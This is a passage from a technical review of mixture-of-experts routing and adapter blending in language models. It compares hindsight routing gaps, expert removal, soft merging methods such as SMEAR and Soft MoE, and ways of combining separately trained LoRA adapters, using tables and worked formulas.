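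The method needed 49,000 training questions with known answers, including science and common-sense questions like those in several of the tests. None of the training questions covered mathematics, and the gains on the mathematics test were smaller than average, at 2.9 to 5.2 points. Other methods adjust the gate weights separately for each question, which requires several times as much computation.

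### How much of the gap is hindsight

Both studies measure the routing gap against the best route chosen after the next token is known. Suppose "so" and "thus" are equally good and equally likely continuations of a solution, and one route gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% while another gives 30% and 70%. A router that can't know which word comes next will give that word an average probability of 50%, whichever route it picks. Choosing the route after seeing the word always gives 70%. The routing gap is then 20 percentage points, about the same as on the fragile tokens, even though no router could do better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the next token came up by chance.

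Picking the best of many routes inflates the result further. The highest of 33 normally distributed values is on average 2.08 standard deviations above the mean. If the router's route was typical of the 33, a standard deviation of about 10 points between routes would produce a gap of about 20 points. So we can't tell from the gap alone whether anything in the token's vector indicates which route is better.

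The solutions also came from the models under test. When a model samples tokens from its own probabilities, no other fixed set of probabilities has a lower expected log loss on them. This gives the router's own route an advantage over a typical alternative, although keeping only correct solutions may offset it. A rank slightly better than chance is therefore weak evidence that the router chose well.

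The choice of oracle weights depends on the answer to the whole question, which biases the oracle's score upward. If a model guessed among four options, and 33 routes gave independent guesses, at least one would be right 99.99% of the time. Real routes agree much more than independent guesses would, but the bias is still upward. In the table above, even the routers trained directly on the oracle weights recovered only 41% to 53% of the gap.

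Picking the best of several answers with hindsight can give a much higher score than picking without it, even when the routing method is unchanged. In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer difficult science questions 32 times each. At least one answer was right for 85.4% of the questions, but accuracy was only 59.1% when a verifier picked an answer without knowing which was right. When they also randomised the lower-ranked experts, the score with hindsight rose by 6.5 points to 91.9%, and the score without it rose by 3.5 points to 62.6%.

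The true oracle route may be better than the best of the 33 sampled routes, because Qwen3 can choose eight of 128 experts in about 1.4 trillion ways. Yoon and colleagues also changed only one layer at a time, so the gaps they measured can't be added across layers. The fragile gaps of the three layers they tested in Qwen3 sum to 45 points, and the probability could rise by only about 60 points in total. Similar gaps in the model's other 45 layers would push the sum far past that limit.

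### Random choices and missing experts

Learned routing may not be essential in every layer. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UniPool*, replaced it with random choices in one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy on five tests fell by 1.0 point in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.6 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

This result is compatible with the large gaps that Yoon and colleagues found. Comparing learned routing with random routing measures how much the learned choice improves on an average one, whereas Yoon and colleagues measured how far it falls short of the best one. If the learned choice is close to average, it will barely beat random routing, but the best choice can still be much better. On confident tokens, both differences should be small because nearly all plausible routes work.

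Removing experts can also do little harm. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) zeroed the outputs of the highest-weighted experts in OLMoE, at one token and in one layer at a time. In the five early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. A rise of 0.083 is equivalent to multiplying the correct token's probability by about 0.92. The last layer was more sensitive. Removing two experts there raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to multiplying the probability by 0.65.

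You can't tell which experts matter most from records of how a model routes tokens. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to delete, including how often each expert runs and how large its output is. In three models, none of the four reliably predicted the harm from removing an expert at a given token. The expert's gate weight for that token predicted the harm only weakly, and only in OLMoE's last layer.

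Models can train even with fixed routing. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained models with about 80 million parameters using several kinds of routing. Fixed random routing, hashing (a fixed rule that assigns inputs to experts) and top-1 routing raised perplexity by only 1.1 to 2.2 from about 34. But the experts in these models had adapted to their routing during training, unlike an expert that suddenly receives unfamiliar tokens.

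#### When removal does serious harm

Some experts have no substitute. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identified a few experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 whose removal made the models repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason. These experts were largely the same whether the input was English, Chinese, mathematics or code. Results averaged over randomly chosen experts can hide such cases.

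The measured harm from removing experts also depends on the test text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of GPT-OSS-20B. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts alone, but it rose substantially when they included the answers that followed. The removal test on OLMoE used encyclopedia text, so it may understate the harm when a model writes a long answer.

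### What an expert specialises in

It is tempting to call a choice wrong when a legal question goes to an expert that usually handles chemistry. Wang and colleagues argue that experts rarely divide work along such lines. A router with linear scores is a fixed matrix $P$, so for two token vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ the scores can differ by at most

$$\|Ph_1 - Ph_2\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_1 - h_2\|.$$

Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, whatever their subjects, but the matrix can also give similar scores to very different vectors.

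To test whether expert choice follows the subject, researchers took 60 models' solutions to 30 mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. They compared which experts handled most of the tokens in each solution. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. A model's writing style seemed to affect the choice of experts as much as the problem did. A routing error is therefore hard to recognise from an expert's apparent subject, so researchers have to measure the loss.

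Experts still have distinct effects. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) raised the scores of selected experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B so that, after a colon in computer code, 32 of the 48 layers used the experts that usually handle a colon in a clock time. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%. Promoting random experts just as strongly produced a share of 2%. A consistent set of wrong choices across many layers can therefore redirect the output, even though changing one layer often does little.

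To measure how the effect depends on the gate weight, they also promoted experts associated with religion while the model continued neutral prompts. When these experts had an average weight of 0.55, the probability of religious words was about 3.5 times its normal level. At an average weight of 0.27, it was 0.95 times its normal level, which was indistinguishable from no effect. This fits the tie formula, in which the effect of a swap is proportional to the gate weight, although the experiment measured word probabilities rather than loss of quality.

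### Specialisation makes mistakes more expensive

Two models that perform equally well under normal routing can differ in how well they tolerate routing mistakes. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) compared a model that used 7 of 63 small experts plus one shared expert with a model that used 2 of 16 larger experts. Both had a loss of 1.808. The researchers then blocked each token's highest-scoring experts and let the routers choose from the rest. The loss rose faster in the model with small experts, which suggests that its experts were less redundant. Its shared expert was especially hard to replace, since using one more routed expert instead raised the loss to 2.414.

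Huang and colleagues provide a closer comparison, using three models. The first was trained in the ordinary way, with each expert belonging to one layer from the start. For the second, they let every layer use every expert for the first 2,000 of 60,000 steps, then assigned each expert permanently to one layer according to how the layers had used it. These two models had the same number of experts per layer, and both ran one per token. In the third model, all layers shared the experts throughout training. The table shows average accuracy on five tests with normal routing and with random choices in one deep layer.

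| Model | Normal routing | Random choices in one layer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.10 | 43.83 | 1.3 |
| Experts assigned after 2,000 steps | 47.05 | 43.77 | 3.3 |
| Experts shared throughout | 47.16 | 43.10 | 4.1 |

Choosing experts at random in a single layer eliminated the advantage of the two models with more specialised experts, because their accuracy fell further than the ordinary model's. They would still be ahead if mistakes were only occasional. If the layer chose at random for a fraction $q$ of questions, the second model's accuracy would be $47.05 - 3.28q$ and the ordinary model's would be $45.10 - 1.27q$. The second model would therefore be better than the ordinary one as long as $q$ was below about 97%, and the third as long as it was below about 74%. These limits apply to random choices in one layer of fairly small models, and mistakes in several layers at once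 could lower them.

Specialisation doesn't always improve performance. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* measured specialisation by how much loss increased after removing one expert. Training on the same data 32 times instead of once multiplied this increase by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128 smaller ones. The experts became harder to replace while the models overfitted, fitting the repeated text at the expense of new text. Dropout, which randomly sets some outputs to zero during training, reduced the overfitting and the increase in loss from removing an expert. But strong dropout made the models worse when there was little repetition.

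## Blending experts that are trained together

Blending several experts during training can help a model because every expert that contributes to the output gets a learning signal, while a rejected expert gets none. Blending after training can help by hedging against a wrong choice by the router. Developers can get the first benefit alone by blending experts in training and then running only the top one, or the second alone by training experts separately and blending them later.

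Many experiments change both how the experts learn and how the system combines them, so they can't separate the training benefit from the benefit in use. An experiment has to change only how the experts learn to measure the first, and only how the system combines the same trained experts to measure the second.

### What each method blends

Dense soft selection, or dense output averaging, combines the outputs of all the experts, and weighted top-k combines those of a few.

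Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, averaged the experts' parameters instead and ran the single merged network,

$$f\Big(x;\ \sum_i g_i\,\theta_i\Big),$$

where $\theta_i$ contains the parameters of expert $i$. They called the method SMEAR. Suppose each expert is a two-layer network that takes vectors of length $d$ and has $m$ hidden units. Running one expert on $L$ tokens takes about $4Ldm$ operations, so dense averaging of $N$ experts takes $4NLdm$. Merging the parameters takes $2Ndm$, so SMEAR needs $(4L + 2N)dm$ in total. With 128 tokens and 8 experts, that is $528dm$, compared with $4{,}096dm$ for dense averaging.

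The saving depends on merging only once per input. SMEAR's router therefore averages all the token vectors and computes one set of weights for the whole input. Merging separately for each token would increase the computation in this example to $2{,}560dm$ and eliminate more than half of the saving.

Soft MoE, which Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, blends the tokens as well as the outputs. Each expert has one or more slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of all the tokens in the input. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of token $i$ for slot $j$, the two sets of weights are

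$$D_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{S_{i'j}}}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{S_{ij'}}}.$$

The dispatch weights $D$ sum to one over the tokens and determine what goes into each slot. The combine weights $C$ sum to one over the slots and turn the experts' outputs back into one vector per token.

Suppose two tokens have the values 2 and 6, and two experts have one slot each. The first token has a weight of 0.75 in the first slot and 0.25 in the second, and the second token has the opposite weights, so the slots contain 3 and 5. If the first expert doubles its input and the second reverses the sign, their outputs are 6 and −5. Using the same weights to combine these outputs, the first token's new value is $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times (-5) = 3.25$.

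| Method | Input to each expert | What the method averages | Expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense output averaging | Every token | Outputs of all experts | $N$ per token |
| Weighted top-k | Tokens that select it | Outputs of selected experts | $k$ per token |
| SMEAR | None; the merged expert gets every token | Parameters | One per token, plus one merge per input |
| Soft MoE | Averages of all tokens | Tokens, then outputs | One per slot |

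Each expert in Soft MoE runs once for each of its slots, so adding experts requires almost no extra computation if the total number of slots stays the same. Memory use still grows with every expert.

### Why Soft MoE suits images better than text

If the second token in the example changes from 6 to 10 and the weights stay the same, the first token's output changes from 3.25 to 4. An image classifier can allow this because it receives all parts of the image together. A language model must predict each token from only the earlier ones. In training, it processes a whole passage at once, so mixing the tokens would reveal the tokens it has to predict. When it generates text, the later tokens don't exist yet.

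A developer could recompute the slots at each position from the tokens so far, but every expert would then run at every position, which would take as much computation as dense soft selection. Puigcerver and colleagues left text generation to future work. Mixture of Tokens, a 2024 method, mixes tokens from different inputs instead. Zasada, Struski and colleagues warn in *SoftMoE* (2026) that this mixing could leak information from one input to another.

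Soft MoE worked well on images. A version with 128 experts and 3.7 billion parameters processed an image in 1.5 milliseconds, while a large ordinary image model took 8.6. After about the same training time, Soft MoE scored 82.9% and the ordinary model 82.7% on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, when given ten examples of each class. *Exploring Speaker Diarization with Mixture of Experts* (2025) has since applied the method to audio to identify who is speaking when.

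Learned blending explains only part of the gain. In a smaller model, Puigcerver and colleagues compared several fixed rules with the learned one.

| Routing | ImageNet accuracy, ten examples per class |
|---|---|
| No separate experts | 62.3% |
| Each image position has a fixed expert | 69.1% |
| Equal mixing of all tokens and outputs | 70.0% |
| Learned mixing | 74.8% |

Adding 256 experts without a learned router produced more than half of the improvement. Soft MoE also never skips tokens, whereas conventional routers skip them when an expert is full. With 16 to 32 experts and no spare capacity, conventional routers commonly skipped about 15% of tokens. Soft MoE's advantage over sparse routing therefore comes from better training, blending experts during use, and not skipping tokens.

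### SMEAR against hard routing

Muqeeth and colleagues added small expert networks to two frozen models and trained the experts and routers together. One model, T5, handled eight language tasks from the GLUE collection, and the other recognised objects in six styles of image from DomainNet. T5 processes the whole question before it generates an answer, so its routers could average the question's tokens without using later words of the answer.

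The hard routers learned through approximate gradients. The table includes the two best hard routers and a rule that assigned experts by known task or image style. The middle column shows the GLUE average recalculated without CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

| Method | GLUE | GLUE without CoLA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense output averaging | 81.7 | 86.5 | 62.9 |
| SMEAR | 81.6 | 86.4 | 62.0 |
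| Hard routing, REINFORCE | 80.0 | 86.6 | 60.0 |
| Hard routing, top-1 | 78.2 | 85.8 | 60.0 |
| Known task labels | 78.5 | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| One expert with the same total parameters | 80.2 | 86.2 | 60.8 |

SMEAR beat routing by known task labels by 3.1 points on GLUE (the paper's text gives 2.7) and by 0.6 on DomainNet. With label routing, related tasks share experts only if a person arranges it, whereas SMEAR's router learned to use the same experts for several tasks that compare pairs of sentences.

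SMEAR's lead over hard routing is less convincing on GLUE than on DomainNet, where it led by 2.0 points and the standard deviation across five runs was about 0.1. Most of the GLUE lead comes from CoLA, where SMEAR scored 33.8, REINFORCE 14.1 and top-1 routing 2.0. Without CoLA, REINFORCE is slightly ahead. SMEAR also benefited from expert dropout, which randomly disables experts during training. In a test with one run per method, dropout raised SMEAR's GLUE score from 80.2 to 83.1, while REINFORCE scored 79.8 without dropout.

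SMEAR blended its experts both in training and in use, and the hard routers never blended theirs, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of blending at both stages. Muqeeth and colleagues attribute the improvement to exact gradients. Running SMEAR's trained experts one at a time would help test that explanation.

### Sparse routers that are easier to train

Researchers have since tried to keep some advantages of soft selection while running only a few experts per token. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, replaced top-k selection with the weight

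$$g_i = \max(0, s_i).$$

In ReMoE, an expert switches off when its score reaches zero, and by then its weight is already almost zero, so the output doesn't jump. In the paper's example, a small change under top-1 routing turns the weights (0.51, 0) into (0, 0.51), whereas ReMoE's weights would go from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01). A penalty on the weights keeps the average number of active experts near a target. Training multiplies the penalty's strength by 1.2 when too many experts are active and divides it by 1.2 when too few are.

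In a comparison of small language models that used one of eight experts on average, ReMoE scored 40.0 across seven tests and ordinary top-1 routing scored 39.7. Lory, which merges experts' parameters once per segment of text, scored 37.7. ReMoE's small lead over top-1 routing varied by test. ReMoE was 3.0 points ahead at predicting the last word of a passage but 3.7 behind on yes-or-no questions.

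An inactive expert in ReMoE still gets no learning signal, even though Wang and colleagues call the method fully differentiable. This is because $\max(0, s_i)$ has a slope of zero when $s_i$ is negative. The main exception is roughly the first 100 of 60,000 training steps, when more experts are active than the target allows and each expert at first processes over half of the tokens. ReMoE therefore removes the jumps but only partly solves the problem of missing feedback.

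SoftMoE, a 2026 method for text that is unrelated to Soft MoE, has the same limitation. It gives experts weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, then removes experts whose weights fall below a cutoff. Zasada and colleagues acknowledge that the removed experts get no gradient. SoftMoE's new feature is that $k$ need not be a whole number, so training can adjust it separately in each layer. In a ten-layer model, the last three layers ended up with about half of all the active experts. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that routing gaps were largest in the last layer.

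A SoftMoE model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on web text, reached a loss of 2.76 using an average of 1.96 experts per layer, compared with 2.79 for top-2 routing. On a larger text collection, SoftMoE matched top-3 routing's loss of 2.22 using an average of 2.19 experts.

#### Feedback for the rejected experts

According to *ProbMoE* (2026), DenseMixer supplies the missing feedback by sending gradients to all the experts' scores during training, but it leaves routing unchanged at inference. Any improvement over ordinary top-k would therefore come from the change in training.

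In the earlier three-expert example, top-2 selection gave 7.73 and the rejected third expert's score got no gradient, although its output of −6 was exactly right. DenseMixer's formula gives that score a gradient of

$$2(7.73 + 6) \times 0.078 \times (-6 - 6.67) \approx -27,$$

where 0.078 is the third expert's softmax weight and 6.67 is the dense blend. The gradient is negative, so training raises the third expert's score. The drawback is that the formula requires the output of every expert, so training loses much of the saving from sparsity.

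In *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*, Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026) build a router from the internal vectors of a trained dense model, the teacher, and train the sparse model's router to imitate that router's choices. The method improved accuracy and made routing more consistent on two image collections. It also gives the sparse model's router guidance about experts that did not run, although that guidance is only as good as the teacher's routing.

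Soft training doesn't guarantee much blending in use. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) reports on trained four-expert systems that select just enough experts to reach 70% of the total gate weight. In one configuration, the average number selected fell from 1.37 with 8,000 training examples to 1.07 with 800,000. By then, nearly all the weight was on one expert, so blending offered little protection if the router chose the wrong one.

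### An experiment that separates the two benefits

In *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026) trained seven expert adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on text from seven safety-related collections. They represented each prompt as a point in a space of seven traits, such as harmfulness and privacy, and gave each expert a position in that space. An expert's share of a prompt depends on how close it is to the prompt relative to the other experts. The positions come from a game in which each expert is positioned to maximise its total share. The shares for each prompt sum to one and serve as gate weights, so the router is not trained on the experts' losses.

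#### Changing how the experts learn

They first compared five ways of using these shares to train the experts. The last column gives the reduction in log loss per token relative to a pooled model, a single adapter trained on all the data.

| Experts trained on each prompt | Weight of the prompt in training | Improvement over pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | Expert's share | 0.0693 |
| Three with the largest shares | Expert's share, rescaled | 0.0415 |
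| Three with the largest shares | Equal | 0.0315 |
| Three drawn at random by share | Equal | 0.0282 |
| One drawn at random by share | Full | −0.0156 |

An improvement of 0.0693 multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.07 on average. "Dense" means that every adapter trained on every prompt, with its own loss multiplied by its share. The adapters ran separately during training, and their outputs were never blended. Training therefore used the error that Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 1991, with fixed gate weights.

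The test scored all five sets of experts by $\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i$, the expected loss of drawing one expert at random, so it involved no blending. The comparison therefore measures a training benefit. The "hard" version drew an expert by share instead of always using the top one, so the comparison also doesn't test hard selection in its usual sense.

The dense and hard versions gave each adapter the same average weight during training, but each adapter learned from all the prompts in the dense version and only about a seventh of them in the hard version. The expert with the largest share was the best one for 70.5% of prompts after dense training and 70.6% after hard training, even though the losses differed by 0.085. The best expert chosen with hindsight was also worse after sparser training, so the experts themselves had learned less.

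All five results come from one data seed. The gaps are much larger than the 0.0017 standard deviation between repeated runs of the system, but they could change with a different data split. Dense training also trained seven adapters on each prompt, so much of the gain may come from using the data more. A pooled adapter couldn't benefit from the same amount of training, because it overfitted when trained on each batch seven times.

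#### Changing how the system uses them

Another comparison used the same set of densely trained experts throughout and changed only how the system used them. The system blended the experts by averaging the probabilities they gave to the whole text, which is equivalent to giving more weight to experts that have predicted the text well so far.

| Use of the same experts | Log loss | Improvement over pooled model |
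|---|---|---|
| Draw one by share | 1.9426 | 0.0726 |
| Use the top expert | 1.9298 | 0.0854 |
| Blend the top three | 1.9066 | 0.1086 |
| Blend all seven | 1.9059 | 0.1093 |

Blending all seven experts lowered the loss by 0.0239 compared with using only the top expert, and this benefit arises purely at inference. Blending the top three gave 97% of that benefit with three runs of the model instead of seven.

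Blending helped far more when the router had no useful information. Choosing an expert uniformly at random was 0.4144 worse than the pooled model, while blending the same experts with equal weights was 0.0661 better. Blending gave less protection when Lovett and colleagues kept the uneven weights but assigned them to the wrong experts, which left even the blend 0.0671 worse than the pooled model.

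They also compared their router with a linear one trained on the experts' losses. When the system drew one expert by gate weight, their router was better by 0.071 to 0.090 on four data splits. When it blended the experts, the two routers differed by at most 0.0017, and neither was consistently better. The difference was this small partly because the system blended whole texts, which lets the weights correct themselves. In a version that blended each token separately, the difference on one split was 0.010.

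These losses include the prompts as well as the answers. On seven unfamiliar datasets, the blends beat the pooled model on the full text, but none beat it on the answers alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how blending works than about how well a model answers.

#### Experts inside layers

The adapters above each made complete predictions. Lovett and colleagues also made seven expert copies of part of each of four layers in the same model, and trained them with several gates that each chose once per prompt. Over three data splits, a dense gate was 0.0162 better than the pooled adapter, a top-2 gate was 0.0060 worse and a top-1 gate was 0.0393 worse. Each gate worked the same way during training and use, so these results combine the benefits from both stages. They tried routers that chose separately for every token on only one split, and all of them did worse than the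 pooled adapter.

### Weaker specialists and interference

Experts trained as part of a blend may not work well alone. Lovett and colleagues trained seven adapters jointly with a learned dense gate and compared them with seven trained separately using the game's shares. The losses below are for one data split, on which the pooled model's loss was 2.0154.

| Training | All experts blended | Best single expert, with hindsight |
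|---|---|---|
| Jointly, with a learned dense gate | 1.8864 | 1.9675 |
| Separately, with the game's shares | 1.8899 | 1.8727 |

The blends were almost equally good, but the jointly trained experts were much weaker alone, even with the best one chosen for each prompt. Jacobs and colleagues described this problem of experts correcting one another. If a developer later switches such a model to hard selection to save computation, even perfect routing can't recover the quality of the blend.

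A learned gate seems to be part of the cause. When Lovett and colleagues trained the adapters jointly but fixed the gate to the game's shares, the expert that the gate weighted most heavily was the best one on 90% of prompts, compared with 1.7% for the learned dense gate. The fixed gate produced a slightly worse blend, at 1.9110, but took a seventh of the training computation that the separate adapters needed.

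Merging parameters can also cause interference, because a change that helps one expert's task may disrupt another's. On DomainNet, SMEAR scored 0.9 points below dense output averaging, although doubling the number of experts raised SMEAR's score from 62.0 to 62.8. Dense averaging took only about 1.3 times as long as SMEAR there, since the experts were small additions to a larger model. Merging would save more time if the experts accounted for most of the computation.

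Interference depends heavily on whether the merge can change with the input. Lovett and colleagues used each prompt's gate weights to combine their separately trained adapters inside one network. Because the adapters are linear within each layer, this is equivalent to merging their parameters for that prompt. The loss was 1.8932, only 0.0033 higher than when they ran the adapters separately and blended the predictions. When they merged the adapters once for all prompts, even the best of 42 merges did worse than the pooled model.

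## Combining adapters that were trained separately

Developers often combine adapters that different groups trained for different purposes. Most of these are low-rank adapters (LoRAs). A LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ of the original model unchanged and adds an update to its output:

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the input $x$ to a few numbers, and $B$ expands them again. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ compresses $x$ to six numbers, $A$ and $B$ together contain 49,152. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a whole adapter of this kind for the language model Llama-2-7B takes up 12.6 MB.

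Files this small are easy to share. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 2,300 public adapters for that one model. An organisation that can't release its private data may still be able to release an adapter trained on it. But each of these adapters was trained alone, with its updates at full strength in every layer.

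### What blending does to an update

Suppose two adapters each add an update of length 10 to a token's vector, and a router weights the updates 0.6 and 0.4. The combined update depends on their directions.

| Second update relative to first | First update | Second update | Blend | Length of blend | Distance from first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
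| Perpendicular | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Opposite | (10, 0) | (−10, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 8 |

If the first adapter is the right one, blending applies its update at 60% strength and adds part of an unrelated update. Weights that sum to one preserve the update's length only when the updates point the same way. Adding both updates at full strength is also wrong. In the perpendicular case it gives (10, 10), which is 10 away from the right update.

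Adapters for different tasks seem to be closer to the perpendicular case. In *LoRASpace*, Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues (2026) examined 48 adapters for varied language tasks. Representing them all together took about 96% as many directions as representing each one separately, so they had little in common.

Blending still reduces the error when the router chooses the wrong adapter. In the perpendicular case, running the wrong adapter produces an update 14.1 away from the right one. By the earlier two-expert formula, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a smaller expected squared distance than hard selection if the router's top choice is right less than 80% of the time. But distance is only a rough guide to task errors, because later layers may handle a weakened or mixed update badly.

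### Training a router to pick one adapter

Hard selection with a renormalised top-1 weight keeps the chosen adapter at full strength, but the weight is always 1, so it gives the router no gradient to train on. Keeping the original softmax weight, as the Switch Transformer does, provides a gradient but scales down the adapter's update.

A straight-through estimator uses one set of weights to compute the output and another to compute the gradient. Let $p$ be the softmax weights, and let $Y_{\text{hard}}$ be 1 for the top adapter and 0 for the others. The weights are

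$$Y = \text{stop}(Y_{\text{hard}} - p) + p,$$

where "stop" tells the training software to treat the term in brackets as a constant. The two copies of $p$ cancel in the output, which leaves $Y_{\text{hard}}$, but only the second copy contributes to the gradient.

For example, suppose two adapters have softmax weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and outputs of 10 and 4, and the correct answer is 4. The system outputs 10. The soft blend would be 7.6, so under squared error the gradient for the first score is

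$$2(10 - 4) \times 0.6 \times (10 - 7.6) = 17.3,$$

and for the second it is −17.3. Training therefore lowers the first score and raises the second, even though the second adapter contributed nothing to the output. This is the same kind of gradient as DenseMixer's, but running every expert during training is affordable here because there are only a few small adapters.

### Hard selection among frozen reasoning adapters

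Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, tested this method on adapters for five tasks: school mathematics, science questions, medical questions, reading comprehension and grammatical judgement. They trained each adapter separately by reinforcement learning and then froze it. They then trained an extra adapter on the attention layers and a linear router that picks one of the frozen adapters for each token. They trained both on solutions generated by the frozen adapters, for at most 1,000 prompts per task.

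They compared it with several soft methods. LoRA-Mixer uses a weighted blend of adapters and retrains them, penalizing large changes from their original parameters. MoLE, from *Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2024), also learns weights for blending. LoraHub (2023) uses a few examples to search for one fixed set of merging weights. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks for two sizes of Llama model.

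| Method | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own adapter | 72.69 | 79.72 |
| One adapter per prompt, chosen by a classifier | 72.79 | 79.87 |
| Hard selection per token | 72.07 | 79.80 |
| Hard selection per token, without the extra adapter | 67.51 | 78.65 |
| LoRA-Mixer, normalised top-2 | 70.81 | 78.33 |
| MoLE, better of two settings | 68.66 | 78.50 |
| LoraHub | 67.75 | 75.76 |
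| LoRA-Mixer, top-1 scaled by its softmax weight | 65.67 | 77.74 |

Hard selection also beat normalised top-2 by 0.8 points on a Gemma model and 1.4 on a Qwen model. On the 3B Llama model, it trained about 73 million parameters, compared with 606 million for LoRA-Mixer.

The methods differed in more than the selection rule, though. LoRA-Mixer could change the task adapters, while the hard method could train the extra attention adapter. Without that adapter, hard selection scored below normalised top-2 on the 3B model and was only 0.3 points ahead on the 8B model. A fairer test of blending would give a soft router the same frozen task adapters and extra attention adapter.

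In another experiment, Molavi and colleagues isolated the effect of changing an adapter's strength between training and testing. They trained the router and the extra adapter with the top adapter's output multiplied by its softmax weight, then tested with that adapter at full strength. Accuracy was 5.6 points lower on the 3B model (66.49) and 2.4 points lower on the 8B model (77.42) than when they used full strength throughout.

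They also argue that normalised top-2 routing often behaves almost like top-1, but the weights on the mathematics task don't show this. The larger of the two weights averaged 0.71, which favours one adapter but still leaves 0.29 for the other. If the larger weight were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, it would average 0.75.

The tasks were also easy to tell apart. The classifier identified the right one for 99.4% of prompts according to the paper's table, or 99.7% according to its text, and its task accuracy was slightly higher than per-token routing's. These results therefore provide little evidence about blending when the router is often wrong or no adapter fits the task.

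### When no adapter matches the task

*Retrieval-Augmented Mixture of LoRA Experts for Uploadable Machine Learning* (2024) tested both situations with the 48 adapters that Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues later examined. For each query, a retriever found the three adapters whose training examples were most similar to it. The system then used only the most similar adapter, averaged the three adapters' outputs equally, or averaged their parameters. Because the adapters and the retriever stayed the same, this test compares the selection rules more cleanly. The researchers repeated it after removing the adapter trained for each query's task.

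| Method | 7B, match available | 7B, match removed | 13B, match available | 13B, match removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top adapter only | 51.2 | 43.0 | 59.0 | 48.9 |
| Average of outputs | 49.8 | 45.6 | 58.8 | 53.5 |
| Average of parameters | 41.6 | 40.2 | 52.7 | 48.9 |
| Learned weights | 51.8 | 47.7 | 59.6 | 53.7 |

Hard selection was slightly better than averaging outputs when the matching adapter was available, and 2.6 to 4.6 points worse when it wasn't. *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) also found that selection did well when the pool included the matching adapter. Always using the matching adapter would have scored 55.4 on the 7B model and 63.6 on the 13B model, so retrieval errors lowered hard selection's score by more than 4 points on each.

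The last row of the table shows the results for a small additional router that compares the adapters' outputs and weights them for each input. It was trained on only 40% of the adapters but scored highest in every column, though it beat equal averaging by just 0.2 points on the 13B model with the match removed.

D Souza and colleagues varied the number of blended adapters from 1 to 20 and found that performance peaked at three, whether or not the matching adapter was available. With equal weights, adding adapters weakens each one, from a third of its full strength in a blend of three to a twentieth in a blend of twenty.

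### Merging adapters into one

Averaging the parameters did much worse than averaging the outputs because of the way a LoRA is built. Within a layer, averaging outputs is equivalent to averaging the products $BA$. Averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately gives a different result. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4,

$$(0.6B_1 + 0.4B_2)(0.6A_1 + 0.4A_2) = 0.36B_1A_1 + 0.16B_2A_2 + 0.24(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1).$$

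The first adapter's strength falls to 0.36, and the last two terms are cross-terms, which combine halves of different adapters that weren't trained together. On the same 48 adapters, Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues measured a score of 53.6 when averaging outputs and 43.6 when averaging the matrices, and they attribute the gap to these cross-terms.

LoraHub also combines the matrices separately, but it tunes the weights on examples of the target task. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested LoraHub and other methods on 958 adapters that users uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They had 100 examples for each of 62 tasks and also trained a new adapter on those examples. The table gives average accuracy with and without the new adapter in the pool.

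| Method | Without new adapter | With new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of 30 adapters | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| Arrow, choosing among 30 adapters | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| LoraHub, 30 adapters | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| Liu and colleagues' tuned merge, 30 adapters | 65.2 | 67.5 |

The original model scored 46.7, and the new adapter alone scored 65.7. Equal averaging lost most of the new adapter's benefit, as we would expect if averaging reduced the adapter to about a thirtieth of its strength. Arrow, which routes each token in each layer, scored 4.4 points lower than the new adapter alone, even with that adapter in its pool.

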